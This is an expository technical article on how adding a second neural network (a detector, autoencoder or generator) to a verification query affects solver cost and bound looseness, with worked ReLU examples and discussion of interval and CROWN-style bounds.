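# Solver cost and bound looseness when a verification query contains several neural networks

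## Verification queries that contain more than one network

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network has a stated property on every input in some set. Testing cannot do this, because each test covers one input and the set usually contains infinitely many. The demand comes mostly from fields where a rare failure is serious, such as avionics or autonomous driving. A user gives the verification software a query, which consists of a network and the property to check, and the software tries to return either a proof or an input on which the property fails.

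Most verification queries contain a single network. Some properties are very hard to specify with only one network, and one remedy is to include a second network in the property itself. The verifier must then analyze both networks, which takes longer and can loosen the bounds it computes.

### Networks, properties and counterexamples

A ReLU network is a chain of layers. Each layer computes several weighted sums of its inputs, adds a constant to each sum, and applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), to every result. A ReLU is "on" when its input is positive, which it leaves unchanged, and "off" when its input is negative, which it replaces with zero. The final layer often omits the ReLU so that the outputs can be negative. Because a ReLU is linear in each state, fixing every ReLU as on or off makes the whole network a single linear function. Most of the methods below rely on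 this.

The input region X is the set of inputs that matter, usually a box that gives each input number a lower and an upper limit. The property ψ is a condition on the outputs, for instance that a digit classifier's score for "7" stays above its scores for the other digits. The claim to prove about a network f is then:

for every x in X, ψ(f(x)) holds.

In practice, verifiers search for a counterexample, an x in X at which ψ(f(x)) fails, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes. If none exists, the search problem is "unsatisfiable" and the property is proved.

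Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. The organisers of the field's annual competition run each submitted input through a fixed reference program and allow no tolerance on the input limits (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). A false claim of proof is harder to catch because, except on a few benchmarks whose designers built in the right answer, the organisers can recognise one only when another tool produces a valid counterexample.

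### The stop-sign property

In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) give the example of a network f that takes images from a car's front camera and outputs one of four commands (left, right, accelerate or decelerate). The car should slow down whenever a stop sign comes into view. They use this requirement to show the limits of ordinary properties. Stating it over pixels would mean describing every position, shape, angle and colour in which a stop sign can appear. They point out that if this were possible, machine learning would not be needed to detect stop signs.

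Their way round the problem is to train a second network g that looks at the same picture x and outputs "yes" or "no", and then to write:

if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate".

Xie and colleagues call g a specification network. The driving network f, which the user wants to prove correct, is the checked network. A query that contains two or more networks is a stacked query. A counterexample to this query is a picture on which g outputs "yes" and f outputs anything other than "decelerate", so the solver has to follow the computation of both networks to search for one. Each neuron becomes a constraint, and the query includes the constraints of both networks, so a solver that can handle one ReLU network can in principle handle the pair. Xie and colleagues built a small language for such properties and tried it on traffic signs and handwritten digits, without substantially changing the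 core of the existing solver.

The proof covers only the pictures on which g outputs "yes", so it establishes less than the English sentence about stop signs. If g misses a real sign, the property holds trivially and f may accelerate. If g reacts to noise, the solver may return a counterexample that no camera would record. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, concede that the guarantee is only as good as the network in the specification, but reply that a person can inspect a counterexample and see which of the two networks is at fault. That helps when verification fails, but less so when it succeeds and g has missed something. Xie and colleagues recommend training g on different data from f, and preferably with a different architecture, so that the two are less likely to share a mistake.

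A specification network can also limit where a property applies. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input, and typically does so poorly on inputs unlike its training data. Requiring f to satisfy the property only where the autoencoder's reconstruction error is below some ε therefore excludes most of the random-noise images that otherwise appear as counterexamples.

### Side by side and in series

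In the stop-sign query both networks receive the same picture, and the property compares what comes out:

```
camera image → detector g → "yes" or "no"
camera image → driver f   → steering command
```

In the side-by-side arrangement, a query contains two networks and compares their outputs. Given identical inputs, it can check whether a retrained or compressed network computes nearly the same function as the original. The inputs can also be different but related. For example, to check that an estimator never gives a smaller output for a larger input, a user gives two copies of it two inputs, the second at least as large as the first, and compares the results.

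The other arrangement puts one network in front of another. Wu and colleagues wanted to prove that an image classifier withstands changes such as fog or blur. No simple formula describes the set of all pictures of one street sign under varying weather, so they used a generator, a network that takes an image and a short list of numbers (the latent vector) and produces an altered image. The input region then becomes a small ball of latent vectors, and the claim is that the classifier outputs the right label for every image the generator makes from that ball:

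```
latent vector → generator G → image → classifier f → label
```

Here the networks are connected in series, with the generator's output image as the classifier's input. That image is the interface, the layer of values that passes from one network to the next. The query doesn't specify limits for the interface, so the verifier has to work out which images the generator can produce.

Queries that join networks in series are already routine in the competition. Ladner and colleagues list one benchmark that joins a generator to a handwritten-digit classifier, and another that joins a generator of road scenes to a network that estimates the distance to the car in the picture. A third puts a generator in front of the aircraft-taxiing controller from *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021). The generator lets the user describe the input region with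 a few numbers instead of thousands of pixels. The taxiing query uses four, two for the aircraft's state and two latent variables.

Until recently, users had to merge their networks and write all of these as single-network queries, because VNN-LIB, the standard file format for queries, supported only one network with one input and one output. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) describes the general method, which is to build a new network that contains both originals, along with the arithmetic and the comparison between them, and give it to an ordinary verifier. Merging is not always practical. Some database software uses a tree of networks in which the output of one selects which network runs next, and the people who turned this into a competition benchmark found the selection step so awkward that they trained one larger network instead.

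In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object to merging because it prevents a solver from sharing bounds between copies of the same network, and because the verified file is no longer the one that runs in deployment. Their new version of the format lets a query declare several networks and mark two of them as identical, or as having the same structure but different weights. Every benchmark in the 2026 competition's regular track was available in both the old and new formats. Declaring two networks separately gives a solver useful information about structure, but it does not reduce the number of neurons in the problem.

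### How a verifier reaches an answer

Bound propagation takes little computation compared with the rest of the work. Starting from the bounds on the inputs, the verifier computes a lower and upper bound for every weighted sum in the first layer, carries these through the ReLUs, and continues layer by layer to the output. If the output bounds rule out a violation, the proof is complete. The true value never falls outside the computed bounds, but they may be wider than necessary. The looseness of a bound is the gap between it and the true extreme value.

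Almost all of the looseness in a ReLU network starts at unstable neurons. Suppose the computed limits on a ReLU's input z are l and u. If u ≤ 0, the output is always 0, and if l ≥ 0, the output always equals z. In both cases the ReLU is stable. It is exactly linear, so it adds some arithmetic but no looseness, and the verifier never has to split it into separate cases. If l < 0 < u, the ReLU is unstable, because the limits don't determine whether it is on or off. Verifiers usually relax an unstable ReLU, replacing it with simpler constraints that contain its true behaviour. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard relaxation. It bounds the output above by the line u(z − l)/(u − l), which joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and below by a line αz with any slope α between 0 and 1. Everything between the two lines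 counts as possible, including many values that the real ReLU never produces.

When the bounds alone do not decide the query, the verifier uses branch and bound. It picks an unstable ReLU and splits the query into two cases, one with the ReLU on and one with it off. The ReLU is linear in each case, so the verifier can compute tighter bounds, which often make later ReLUs stable too. It discards every case that the new bounds prove safe and splits the rest again. The property is proved once no cases remain. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* that the choice of ReLU matters a great deal, especially near the start, because a poor early choice means doing much the same work twice. Some verifiers instead split the input box into smaller boxes, which suits queries with few inputs.

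A verifier that stops after bound propagation is incomplete. It never reports a false property as proved, but it can only return "unknown" on many true ones. A complete verifier, given enough time, always returns a proof or a counterexample, usually by branching. In practice verifiers run under a time limit, and in the competition a timeout scores zero, the same as "unknown". Most of these guarantees also treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, while deployed networks use rounded ones. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) exploits this difference to mislead every sound verifier its authors knew of.

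The 2026 competition included a deliberately simple, incomplete tool, SuperSimple, which searches for a counterexample by gradient descent, tries two rounds of bound propagation, and then stops. According to Li and colleagues, alpha-beta-CROWN, the complete verifier that won the competition, starts with nearly the same steps and then uses branch and bound. SuperSimple is a useful bounds-only baseline because any query it solves did not need branching.

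### A network small enough to work by hand

Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, use a network with two inputs and two ReLUs that shows most of this on one line:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ and x₂ each between 0 and 1.

The input of the first ReLU, x₁ + x₂, lies between 0 and 2. It is never negative, so this ReLU is stable and outputs the sum unchanged. The input of the second ReLU, x₁ − x₂, lies between −1 and 1, so this one is unstable.

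Branch and bound finds the true range of y with a single split. If x₁ ≥ x₂, both ReLUs pass their inputs through and y = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which runs from 0 to 2. If x₁ < x₂, the second ReLU outputs zero and y = x₁ + x₂, which also stays between 0 and 2. The true range is therefore [0, 2]. The property "y is at most 2" holds on this region, but "y is at most 1.5" fails at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. Bound propagation without the split gives a wider range than [0, 2], and all of the excess comes from the second ReLU.

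Stability depends on the input region as well as on the weights. If x₂ could go down to −1, the sum x₁ + x₂ could be negative and the first ReLU would become unstable too, even with the same weights. The user chooses the region for a single network and can keep it small. But the region for the second network in a series comes from the verifier's bounds on the first network's output, so any looseness in those bounds enlarges it.

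A user who adds a detector or a generator to a query that a verifier could already solve needs to know how much work the extra network adds, in neurons, layers and cases to split, and how much looser the bounds become by the time they reach the property.

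## How many neurons, layers and cases a specification network adds

Suppose a driving network has three hidden layers of 100 ReLUs each, and a stop-sign detector has two hidden layers of 50 each. A query containing both has 400 ReLUs, whether the networks run side by side or in series. Side by side, the query has three hidden layers, the depth of the deeper network. In series, the depths add up to five hidden layers, which gives the bounds more layers over which to loosen.

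Two copies of one network count as two networks. *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024) measures how far two networks of the same architecture can disagree by joining both to one shared input, which gives a network roughly twice the size of either. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) compares a network's output on an arbitrary input with its output on a perturbed version of that input, so its encoding contains two copies of every variable and constraint. These include the input variables, whereas a detector that reads the same image as the driving network adds no input variables.

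These totals say fairly little about solving time, because most of the difficulty comes from the unstable ReLUs.

### Each ReLU as a constraint

Xie and colleagues turn their queries into formulas for an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. Each neuron gets one variable Y for its weighted sum and another, X, for its output. Leaving out the neuron's constant, the conditions are:

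```
Y = w₁X₁ + … + wₖXₖ
if Y ≤ 0 then X = 0
if Y > 0 then X = Y
```

The formula for a whole network joins the conditions for all its neurons with "and", and the stacked query joins the formulas of several networks in the same way. The stop-sign query also requires the two input images to be equal. Marabou, the solver that Xie and colleagues build on, can handle such ReLU conditions as long as the query never negates them. The search for a counterexample meets this requirement because it negates only the property, not the conditions for either network.

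A mixed-integer program expresses the same thing with linear inequalities, plus some variables that must be whole numbers. For an unstable ReLU with input z, output y and input limits l and u, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, add a binary variable a, which must be 0 or 1:

```
y ≥ 0
y ≥ z
y ≤ u·a
y ≤ z − l(1 − a)
```

If a = 0, the third line forces y to zero. If a = 1, the fourth line becomes y ≤ z, so y equals z. A solver can relax the program by letting a take any value between 0 and 1. The largest y the inequalities then allow lies on the upper line of the standard relaxation.

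A stable ReLU needs no binary variable, because the program can set y = 0 or y = z. The number of binary variables therefore equals the number of unstable ReLUs (Tsay, 2026, *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*). In the worst case, each unstable ReLU doubles the number of cases (*Clip-and-Verify*, 2025). In the two-ReLU network worked by hand above, only ReLU(x₁ − x₂) needs a binary variable. The limits on its input z are −1 and 1, so the last two inequalities become y ≤ a and y ≤ z + 1 − a. A second copy of that network with its own pair of inputs would add one more binary variable.

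Tjeng and colleagues measured how much this matters on classifiers of handwritten digits. Each query allowed every pixel of one image to change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Below, "certified" training means training against a provable bound on the worst case, and "adversarial" training means training on deliberately altered images.

| Classifier and training | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs (mean) | Mean time |
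|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional, certified | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
| Small convolutional, certified | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional, adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
| Fully connected, adversarial | 400 | 55 | 3.7 s |
| Fully connected, certified | 500 | 298 | 312 s |

The 500-ReLU classifier took nearly seven times as long to verify as one almost a hundred times its size. The true difference is probably larger, because the solver timed out on 16% of the smaller network's images after 1,200 seconds each.

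A user who trains a detector for a particular query has some control over how long the query takes to solve. Tsay adds penalties for wide bounds and unstable neurons to the training objective, and reports solving times up to four orders of magnitude shorter, with competitive accuracy. Those experiments were on optimisation problems rather than verification, but they used ReLU networks over a whole input box, and nothing in the method seems to rule out training a specification network the same way.

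### What the property adds

The property also adds conditions to the query. The verifier negates the property to search for a counterexample, and the amount of computation this adds depends on how negation changes each part of the property.

The stop-sign rule holds exactly when g(x) = "no" or f(x) = "decelerate", so a counterexample must make both parts false. For the detector, this takes one inequality: its "yes" score must be higher than its "no" score. For the driving network, at least one of "left", "right" and "accelerate" must score at least as high as "decelerate". The solver can branch on these three alternatives, or the user can pose them as separate queries.

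For a network with n classes, requiring one particular class takes n − 1 inequalities that must all hold, which creates no cases. Requiring any class except that one turns the same comparisons into n − 1 alternatives, at least one of which must hold. A detector in the "if" part therefore adds no cases apart from those of its own ReLUs, and the alternatives in the "then" part would exist without it. An "or" in the "if" part does add cases. With separate detectors for stop signs and red lights, "if there is a stop sign or a red light, decelerate" has six alternatives instead of three.

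Bounds can remove some of these alternatives before the solver branches. Tjeng and colleagues drop a class from consideration once its highest possible score is below the lowest possible score of another class. This eliminated about seven of the nine wrong digits on average for the 48,064-ReLU classifier, but none for the slow 500-ReLU classifier.

In the VNN-LIB 2.0 format, the user or a higher-level tool has to do this expansion. Roy and colleagues define a grammar in which an assertion consists of arithmetic comparisons joined by "and" and "or". The grammar has no symbol for an implication or for the highest-scoring class.

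An autoencoder in the "if" part adds many more inequalities than a detector, because the property has to compare the image with its reconstruction. Xie and colleagues measure the distance by the largest difference at any pixel. A distance of at most ε then means that

−ε ≤ xᵢ − g(x)ᵢ ≤ ε for every pixel i,

which is two inequalities per pixel. A 14 × 14 image needs 392 of them, and a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels needs about 300,000. All of them are linear and must hold together, so they create no cases. The choice of distance makes some difference. Tjeng and colleagues show that the sum of absolute differences needs an extra variable for each pixel but no binary variables, while the ordinary Euclidean distance makes the problem quadratic.

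A distance in the "then" part works differently because the solver negates it to search for a counterexample. Suppose the property is that two networks with n outputs never differ by more than ε on any output. A counterexample needs only one output to differ by more than ε, in either direction, so the negation has 2n alternatives. If the property instead limits the sum of the absolute differences, the solver has to consider the sign of each difference, which gives up to 2ⁿ combinations.

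### Queries about any image at all

A typical robustness query starts from one image and lets each pixel change slightly. A property with a detector should hold for every image on which the detector outputs "yes", so the input region is the set of all images. In the language that Xie and colleagues designed, the precondition is "true". This larger region makes far more ReLUs unstable in both networks.

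A ReLU in the first layer has input z = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, where each xᵢ is a pixel value between 0 and 1. If each pixel can move by up to r from its value in one picture, z can move by at most r(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) in either direction, so the ReLU is stable if z starts further from zero than that. Over all images, z ranges from b minus the combined size of the negative weights to b plus the sum of the positive weights. This range is at least five times as wide as the range for r = 0.1. The ReLU is then stable only if b is positive and at least the combined size of the negative weights, or negative and at least as large in size as the sum of the positive weights, which should be rare with hundreds of pixels.

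A better bounding method would not help in this layer. Tjeng and colleagues point out that simple interval bounds are already exact here because the pixels vary independently. The unstable ReLUs in this layer are therefore on for some images and off for others. In later layers, some ReLUs appear unstable only because the bounds are loose.

When a region contains only one input, every ReLU is stable. *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods* (2022) describes how the number of unstable ReLUs rises in steps as the region grows. Training can delay the rise, but perhaps not by much. Tjeng and colleagues found that a small certified classifier, trained to withstand changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, had few unstable ReLUs up to a radius of 0.102 and many more beyond it.

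An experiment in the same paper gives some idea of how much wide bounds slow the solver. It used bounds for this classifier computed over all possible images, but each query still covered only the small region around a test image. The mean time per image rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds, not counting about an hour to compute the reusable bounds, and the mean number of cases the solver explored rose from 2 to 650. A query about all images has the same wide bounds and a much larger region to search.

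The condition g(x) = "yes" excludes most of these images, but it constrains the detector's output, and ordinary bound propagation works forward from the pixels. The condition therefore doesn't tighten the bounds in either network unless the verifier can propagate it back to the input.

Queries that contain copies of a network often also leave the input unrestricted, which makes the two effects on solver time hard to separate. Athavale and colleagues report that verifiers for global robustness, which compare two runs of a network without a fixed starting image, have been limited to networks with tens of neurons, while tools for ordinary robustness handle thousands. They attribute the difference to comparing two runs, but the size of the input region probably contributes as well.

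### The experiment of Xie, Kersting and Neider

The first experiment with specification networks used the precondition "true" throughout. Marabou did not accept queries with several networks, so Xie and colleagues extended its input language and added a record of which variables belong to which network. They also changed its output so that a counterexample could contain inputs to several networks. They trained small ReLU networks on the MNIST handwritten digits and on ten classes of German traffic signs, and checked three properties:

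- Property 1: if a detector for class c outputs "yes", the checked network outputs c. This is a simplified form of the stop-sign rule.
- Property 2: if an autoencoder reconstructs the image to within ε and the checked network outputs c, its confidence is above δ. Confidence here is the score for c minus the sum of the other scores divided by the number of classes.
- Property 3: the outputs of two networks differ by at most ε.

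The table gives the size of each pair, and each sum lists the checked network first. Negating each property as described above gives the number of alternatives.

| Property and dataset | Pixels | Hidden ReLUs | Alternatives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, digits | 784 | 30 + 30 | 9 | counterexamples, one timeout |
| 2, digits | 196 | 10 + 10 | 1 | counterexamples |
| 3, digits | 784 | 60 + 60 | 20 | counterexamples |
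| 1, signs | 256 | 36 + 15 | 42 | all proved |
| 2, signs | 256 | 10 + 10 | 1 | counterexamples |
| 3, signs | 256 | 105 + 105 | 86 | counterexamples |

The networks for properties 1 and 3 each had three hidden layers, and those for property 2 had one. Xie and colleagues shrank the traffic signs to 16 × 16 pixels, and the digits for property 2 from 28 × 28 to 14 × 14, to keep the verification tractable. They ran the experiments on a laptop processor with 8 GB of memory and a limit of 1,800 seconds per task.

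Most of the 2,200 tasks are similar, because 2,000 of them concern property 2, which has the smallest networks and no alternatives to branch on. Each dataset had 10 tasks for property 1 (one per class), 200 for property 2 (ten values of ε times twenty of δ) and 10 for property 3 (one per value of ε). Xie and colleagues repeated all of these five times with newly trained networks. Within each repetition, the property 2 tasks differ mainly in their thresholds.

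Marabou timed out on one task, for property 1 on the digits. It proved property 1 for every traffic-sign network (50 tasks) and found a counterexample in all the other tasks. Xie and colleagues had not trained the networks to satisfy any of the properties, so the counterexamples are unsurprising. A counterexample is usually much easier to find than a proof, because the solver can stop at the first one, whereas a proof has to rule out every case. The largest stacked queries, with 210 hidden ReLUs, all ended in counterexamples, and the largest one that ended in a proof had 51 hidden ReLUs.

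Xie and colleagues suspect that the traffic-sign proofs succeeded because the images had a low resolution. The result is still odd, because it means the classifier agreed with the detector on every possible 16 × 16 image, including noise, for which the detector output "yes". The proof would also succeed if the detector never output "yes". One more query could rule this out by finding an image for which it does.

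The autoencoder did help in this experiment. When Xie and colleagues removed it from property 2 and ran the original Marabou on the checked network alone, the counterexamples were mostly random noise, and none looked close to a real digit. With the autoencoder in the query, the examples they display look more like digits.

These results don't show how much more computation the solver needs as networks grow. The networks, conditions and number of pixels all differ between properties, and no property was tested with a series of increasingly large networks. Xie and colleagues say they were not interested in the solver's absolute performance or in how well it scales to huge networks. They wanted to show that an existing solver could handle such properties at all.

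### A generator in place of the autoencoder

Neider later helped run a test that did vary the size of a network. In *VeriFlow*, Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024) replace the autoencoder with a flow model, an invertible network that turns simple random numbers into images. Because it is invertible, it also gives a probability density for each image, so a user can restrict a query to, say, the 1% most typical images of a digit, which correspond to a ball of latent vectors around zero. They report that autoencoders give counterexamples of similar visual quality but don't let the user control how typical the inputs are.

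Replacing the autoencoder also changes the query from one over every image, with the networks side by side, to one with the networks in series. Their depths now add, but the query starts from a bounded region that can be quite small.

The flow models had three coupling layers with 100 neurons and produced 10 × 10 images. A coupling layer leaves some of its inputs unchanged and uses them to compute what it adds to the rest, which makes it easy to invert. Abu Zaid and colleagues placed these models in front of digit classifiers with 1 to 15 layers, and merged each pair into one network because neither of their verifiers accepted two networks. The verifiers were ERAN, which they used for bound propagation without branching, and a newer version of Marabou.

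The experiment tested a true property so that Marabou could not finish early by finding a counterexample. The property was that the classifier labels every image from part of the 1% region for "0" as a zero. With the region fixed, verification time grew linearly with the classifier's depth. Marabou was up to 70 times slower than ERAN, but both finished within seconds, even with 15 layers.

Enlarging the region increased Marabou's time much more than adding fourteen layers did. With the one-layer classifier, Marabou's time rose steeply and reached the 200-second limit on a region for which ERAN found a proof in 20 milliseconds. Abu Zaid and colleagues conjecture that Marabou's initial bounds nearly solve the problem when the region is small but stop being good enough as it grows. That would fit the unstable-ReLU explanation, though they do not report how many ReLUs were unstable. The flow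 model was the same size throughout, so the test does not show how a larger specification network would affect solving time. The test also covers only part of the 1% region, because ERAN's method could not represent the whole region exactly.

### Vision-language models as predicates

A modern vision model would be a far more capable detector than a network with 15 hidden ReLUs, but it is much too large for the encodings above. In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) use one as the specification network without putting its layers in the query. The model is CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a piece of text. They use it to state properties such as "if the classifier outputs 'truck', the image matches 'wheels' more strongly than 'ears'". The checked network is a ResNet18 image classifier with ten classes.

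Encoding this directly would require the solver to handle the whole classifier and CLIP's image encoder. Mangal and colleagues instead start at the classifier's embedding, a list of 512 numbers from which a single linear layer computes the ten class scores. They fit an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) from this embedding to CLIP's 512-number embedding of the same image. CLIP compares an image with a text by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. The cosine is not linear in the image embedding, but when the property compares two texts for the same image, the length of the image embedding cancels and a linear inequality remains.

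The resulting query has 512 input variables, nine inequalities for the predicted class, the affine map and one comparison between concepts. It contains no ReLUs. A general-purpose solver took at most a few seconds on each property that Mangal and colleagues tried.

They decided against checking the properties on all inputs because most possible images are meaningless and such attempts usually fail without producing a useful counterexample. Instead, they computed embeddings of images from the dataset and built a box from the smallest and largest value of each of the 512 numbers in an embedding. This box can include embeddings that no image produces, and it can miss embeddings of real images outside the dataset. A proof about the box is therefore not a proof about images in the sense of the stop-sign rule.

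The affine map is also only approximate, accounting for about 79% of the variation in CLIP's embeddings on test images. Mangal and colleagues show a picture of a plane that the classifier mistakes for a ship. CLIP labels the picture correctly, but applying CLIP's labelling to the mapped embedding gives "ship", so the substitute for the specification network makes the same error as the network it is supposed to check.

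## How approximation error passes from one network into the next

With one more neuron, the two-ReLU network worked by hand earlier becomes a series query. It computes y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) for inputs between 0 and 1, and y ranges from 0 to 2. Suppose a second network takes y as its input and computes

w = ReLU(y − 2.2).

Since y never exceeds 2, the input to this last ReLU never exceeds −0.2, so the ReLU is always off and w is always 0. To prove this without branching, a verifier needs an upper bound on y of at most 2.2, and neither of the two standard bounding methods gives one.

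### Interval bounds

The cheaper method, interval bound propagation, computes a lower and an upper limit for each neuron from the limits in the layer before it. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe each interval by its midpoint μ and half-width r. A layer that computes z = Wx + b changes them as follows:

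```
new μ = Wμ + b
new r = |W| r
```

Here |W| is the weight matrix with each entry replaced by its absolute value. The same rule bounded a first-layer neuron over a range of pixel values, and it now applies to every layer. It allows every input to take its worst value at the same time. Widths are twice the half-widths, so the new width is also |W| times the old width. For a ReLU, the verifier applies the function to both limits. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

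In the example both inputs have half-width 0.5, so both sums in the first layer have half-width 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which gives the same exact limits as before, [0, 2] and [−1, 1]. After the ReLUs the intervals are [0, 2] and [0, 1], and adding them gives y between 0 and 3. But y cannot reach 3, because x₁ + x₂ = 2 requires x₂ = 1 and x₁ − x₂ = 1 requires x₂ = 0. The intervals don't encode the fact that both sums depend on x₂, so they can't exclude this value. The upper bounds on y − 2.2 and w are therefore both 0.8.

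### The triangle relaxation and linear bounds

A tighter method tracks how each neuron depends on the input. For an unstable ReLU with input z in [l, u] and output h, the triangle relaxation keeps the standard relaxation's upper line, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), but replaces its single lower line with two, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z. These three inequalities define the smallest convex region containing the ReLU's graph on that interval.

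The upper line is furthest from the true function at z = 0, where the gap is −ul/(u − l). For ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with l = −1 and u = 1, the gap is 0.5.

A linear program can use all three inequalities for every unstable ReLU, but solving one for each neuron is slow. CROWN, the method that Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, keeps one upper and one lower line per ReLU and works backwards by substitution. To find an upper bound on an output, it takes these steps:

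1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the ReLUs in the last hidden layer.
2. Replace each unstable ReLU with its upper line if its coefficient is positive, or its lower line if the coefficient is negative. Stable ReLUs are already linear.
3. Replace each z with its weighted sum, which leaves a linear expression in the outputs of the layer before.
4. Repeat until only the network's inputs remain.

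CROWN produces a bound a·x + c that holds everywhere in the input box. The bound's largest value over the box is a·μ + c + |a|·r, where μ is the box's center and r is the vector of its half-widths. CROWN takes absolute values only in this last step, so contributions with opposite signs can cancel during the backward pass.

The lines in step 2 depend on l and u, so the verifier first runs the same procedure on every hidden neuron, starting with the earliest layers. For a neuron in the second network of a series, the substitution passes through both networks. Zhang and colleagues report a running time of about one minute on one processor core for a network of over 10,000 neurons.

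In the example, the upper line for ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, so

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5 ≤ 2.5.

Half of the x₂ term has cancelled, and the bound is tighter than the interval bound of 3 but still above 2.2. The input to the last ReLU has limits −2.2 and 0.3, so its upper line gives w ≤ 0.12(y + 2.2) ≤ 0.3.

*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tightens the bound by adjusting the slopes of the lower lines αz with gradient steps, a method now known as α-CROWN. If l and u stay fixed, the best slopes give the same bound as the linear program with triangles. Better slopes can also tighten l and u, and α-CROWN can then give a tighter bound than a linear program whose l and u come from a method that takes less compute. This doesn't help in the example, because both ReLUs have positive coefficients in y, so the upper bound uses only upper lines,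 which have no adjustable slope.

### A ReLU that only looks unstable

| Method | Upper bound on y | Upper bound on y − 2.2 | Upper bound on w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Linear bounds | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| True maximum | 2 | −0.2 | 0 |

Both methods make the last ReLU falsely unstable, because the bounds they compute for its input include positive values although the true input is always negative. The verifier then relaxes a neuron that needed no relaxation, and a mixed-integer solver needs a binary variable for it. If we replace the threshold 2.2 with t, ReLU(y − t) is always off for t ≥ 2, but linear bounds prove this only for t ≥ 2.5 and intervals only for t ≥ 3.

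Most of the final error of 0.3 comes from the last ReLU. The linear bound on w is largest at x₁ = x₂ = 1, where the true value of y is 2 and its bound is 2.5. The last ReLU's upper line has slope 0.12, so it passes on only 0.12 × 0.5 = 0.06 of the first network's error. The other 0.24 is the height of that line above zero at y = 2. If the last ReLU had been stable, it would not have needed this line, and there would have been no error.

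Loose limits also worsen the bounds when a ReLU really is unstable, because the gap −ul/(u − l) grows as either limit moves away from zero. If a verifier uses intervals to find the limits of the last ReLU and linear bounds for everything else, the upper line becomes 0.8y/3 and the bound on w rises from 0.3 to about 0.67, even though the bound on y is still 2.5. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, list this among the main sources of looseness and expect it to be worst in very deep networks.

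A property such as "w is at most 0.1" is therefore true, but neither method proves it. Splitting ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where the error began, would remove the error but add another branch.

### How the second network multiplies the error

The width rule shows what happens to an error after it reaches the interface. Let d be the vector of true widths of the interface values, and let the computed widths be d + e. If the second network's first layer has weights V₁, its computed widths are

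|V₁|(d + e) = |V₁|d + |V₁|e.

The error e is multiplied by the same factor as the true widths. An active ReLU passes the whole error to the next layer, an inactive one blocks it, and an unstable one passes some of it. After m layers, the error therefore contributes at most |Vₘ|…|V₁|e. If the absolute weights into each neuron add up to 5 in each of two layers, an excess of 0.1 in every interface value can grow to 0.1 × 5 × 5 = 2.5. In the small example, the multiplier is 1. If the second network computed ReLU(10(y − 2.2)) instead, the two upper bounds would be 8 and 3, while the true output would still be 0.

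The term |V₁|d also becomes looser in later layers, so the second network adds its own error even when the interface widths are exact. When a controller receives its own earlier output at each time step, this multiplication happens repeatedly.

Linear bounds follow a similar rule with smaller multipliers. Each relaxed ReLU adds to the error at most the absolute value of its coefficient times its gap. The coefficient sums the contributions of all paths from that ReLU to the output, so paths with opposite signs cancel, whereas interval propagation sums their absolute values. A second network may therefore magnify an error only slightly under linear bounds, but it can magnify it much more if most of the paths have the same sign.

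### A box at the interface, or bounds back to the input

A verifier can compute bounds for each value at the interface between the networks, discard everything else about the first network, and analyse the second network on the resulting box. This is sound and shortens every backward pass in the second network, but it loses the dependencies between the interface values.

For example, suppose one network reads a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs p = x and q = 1 − x, and a second network computes ReLU(p + q − 1.5). Since p + q is always 1, this ReLU is always off. But the box that bounds p and q separately between 0 and 1 includes p = q = 1, so it gives the ReLU's input an upper bound of 0.5. If the verifier instead substitutes the expressions for p and q, it gets x + (1 − x) − 1.5 = −0.5, and the ReLU is stable. The box causes the entire error, because the first network has no unstable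 ReLU and the limits on p and q are exact. Bounding two networks separately when they read the same input side by side loses information in a similar way.

With only one interface value, there is no such dependence to lose. In the earlier example, starting the second network from the interval [0, 2.5] gives the same bound of 0.3.

Images are at the other extreme. The generator in the aircraft-taxiing query turns four numbers into an image, so the images it can produce form a set of at most four dimensions in the space of all images. A box around that set lets each pixel vary independently, so most of the box is noise that the generator can't produce. A box at the interface therefore readmits many of the images that the user added the generator to exclude.

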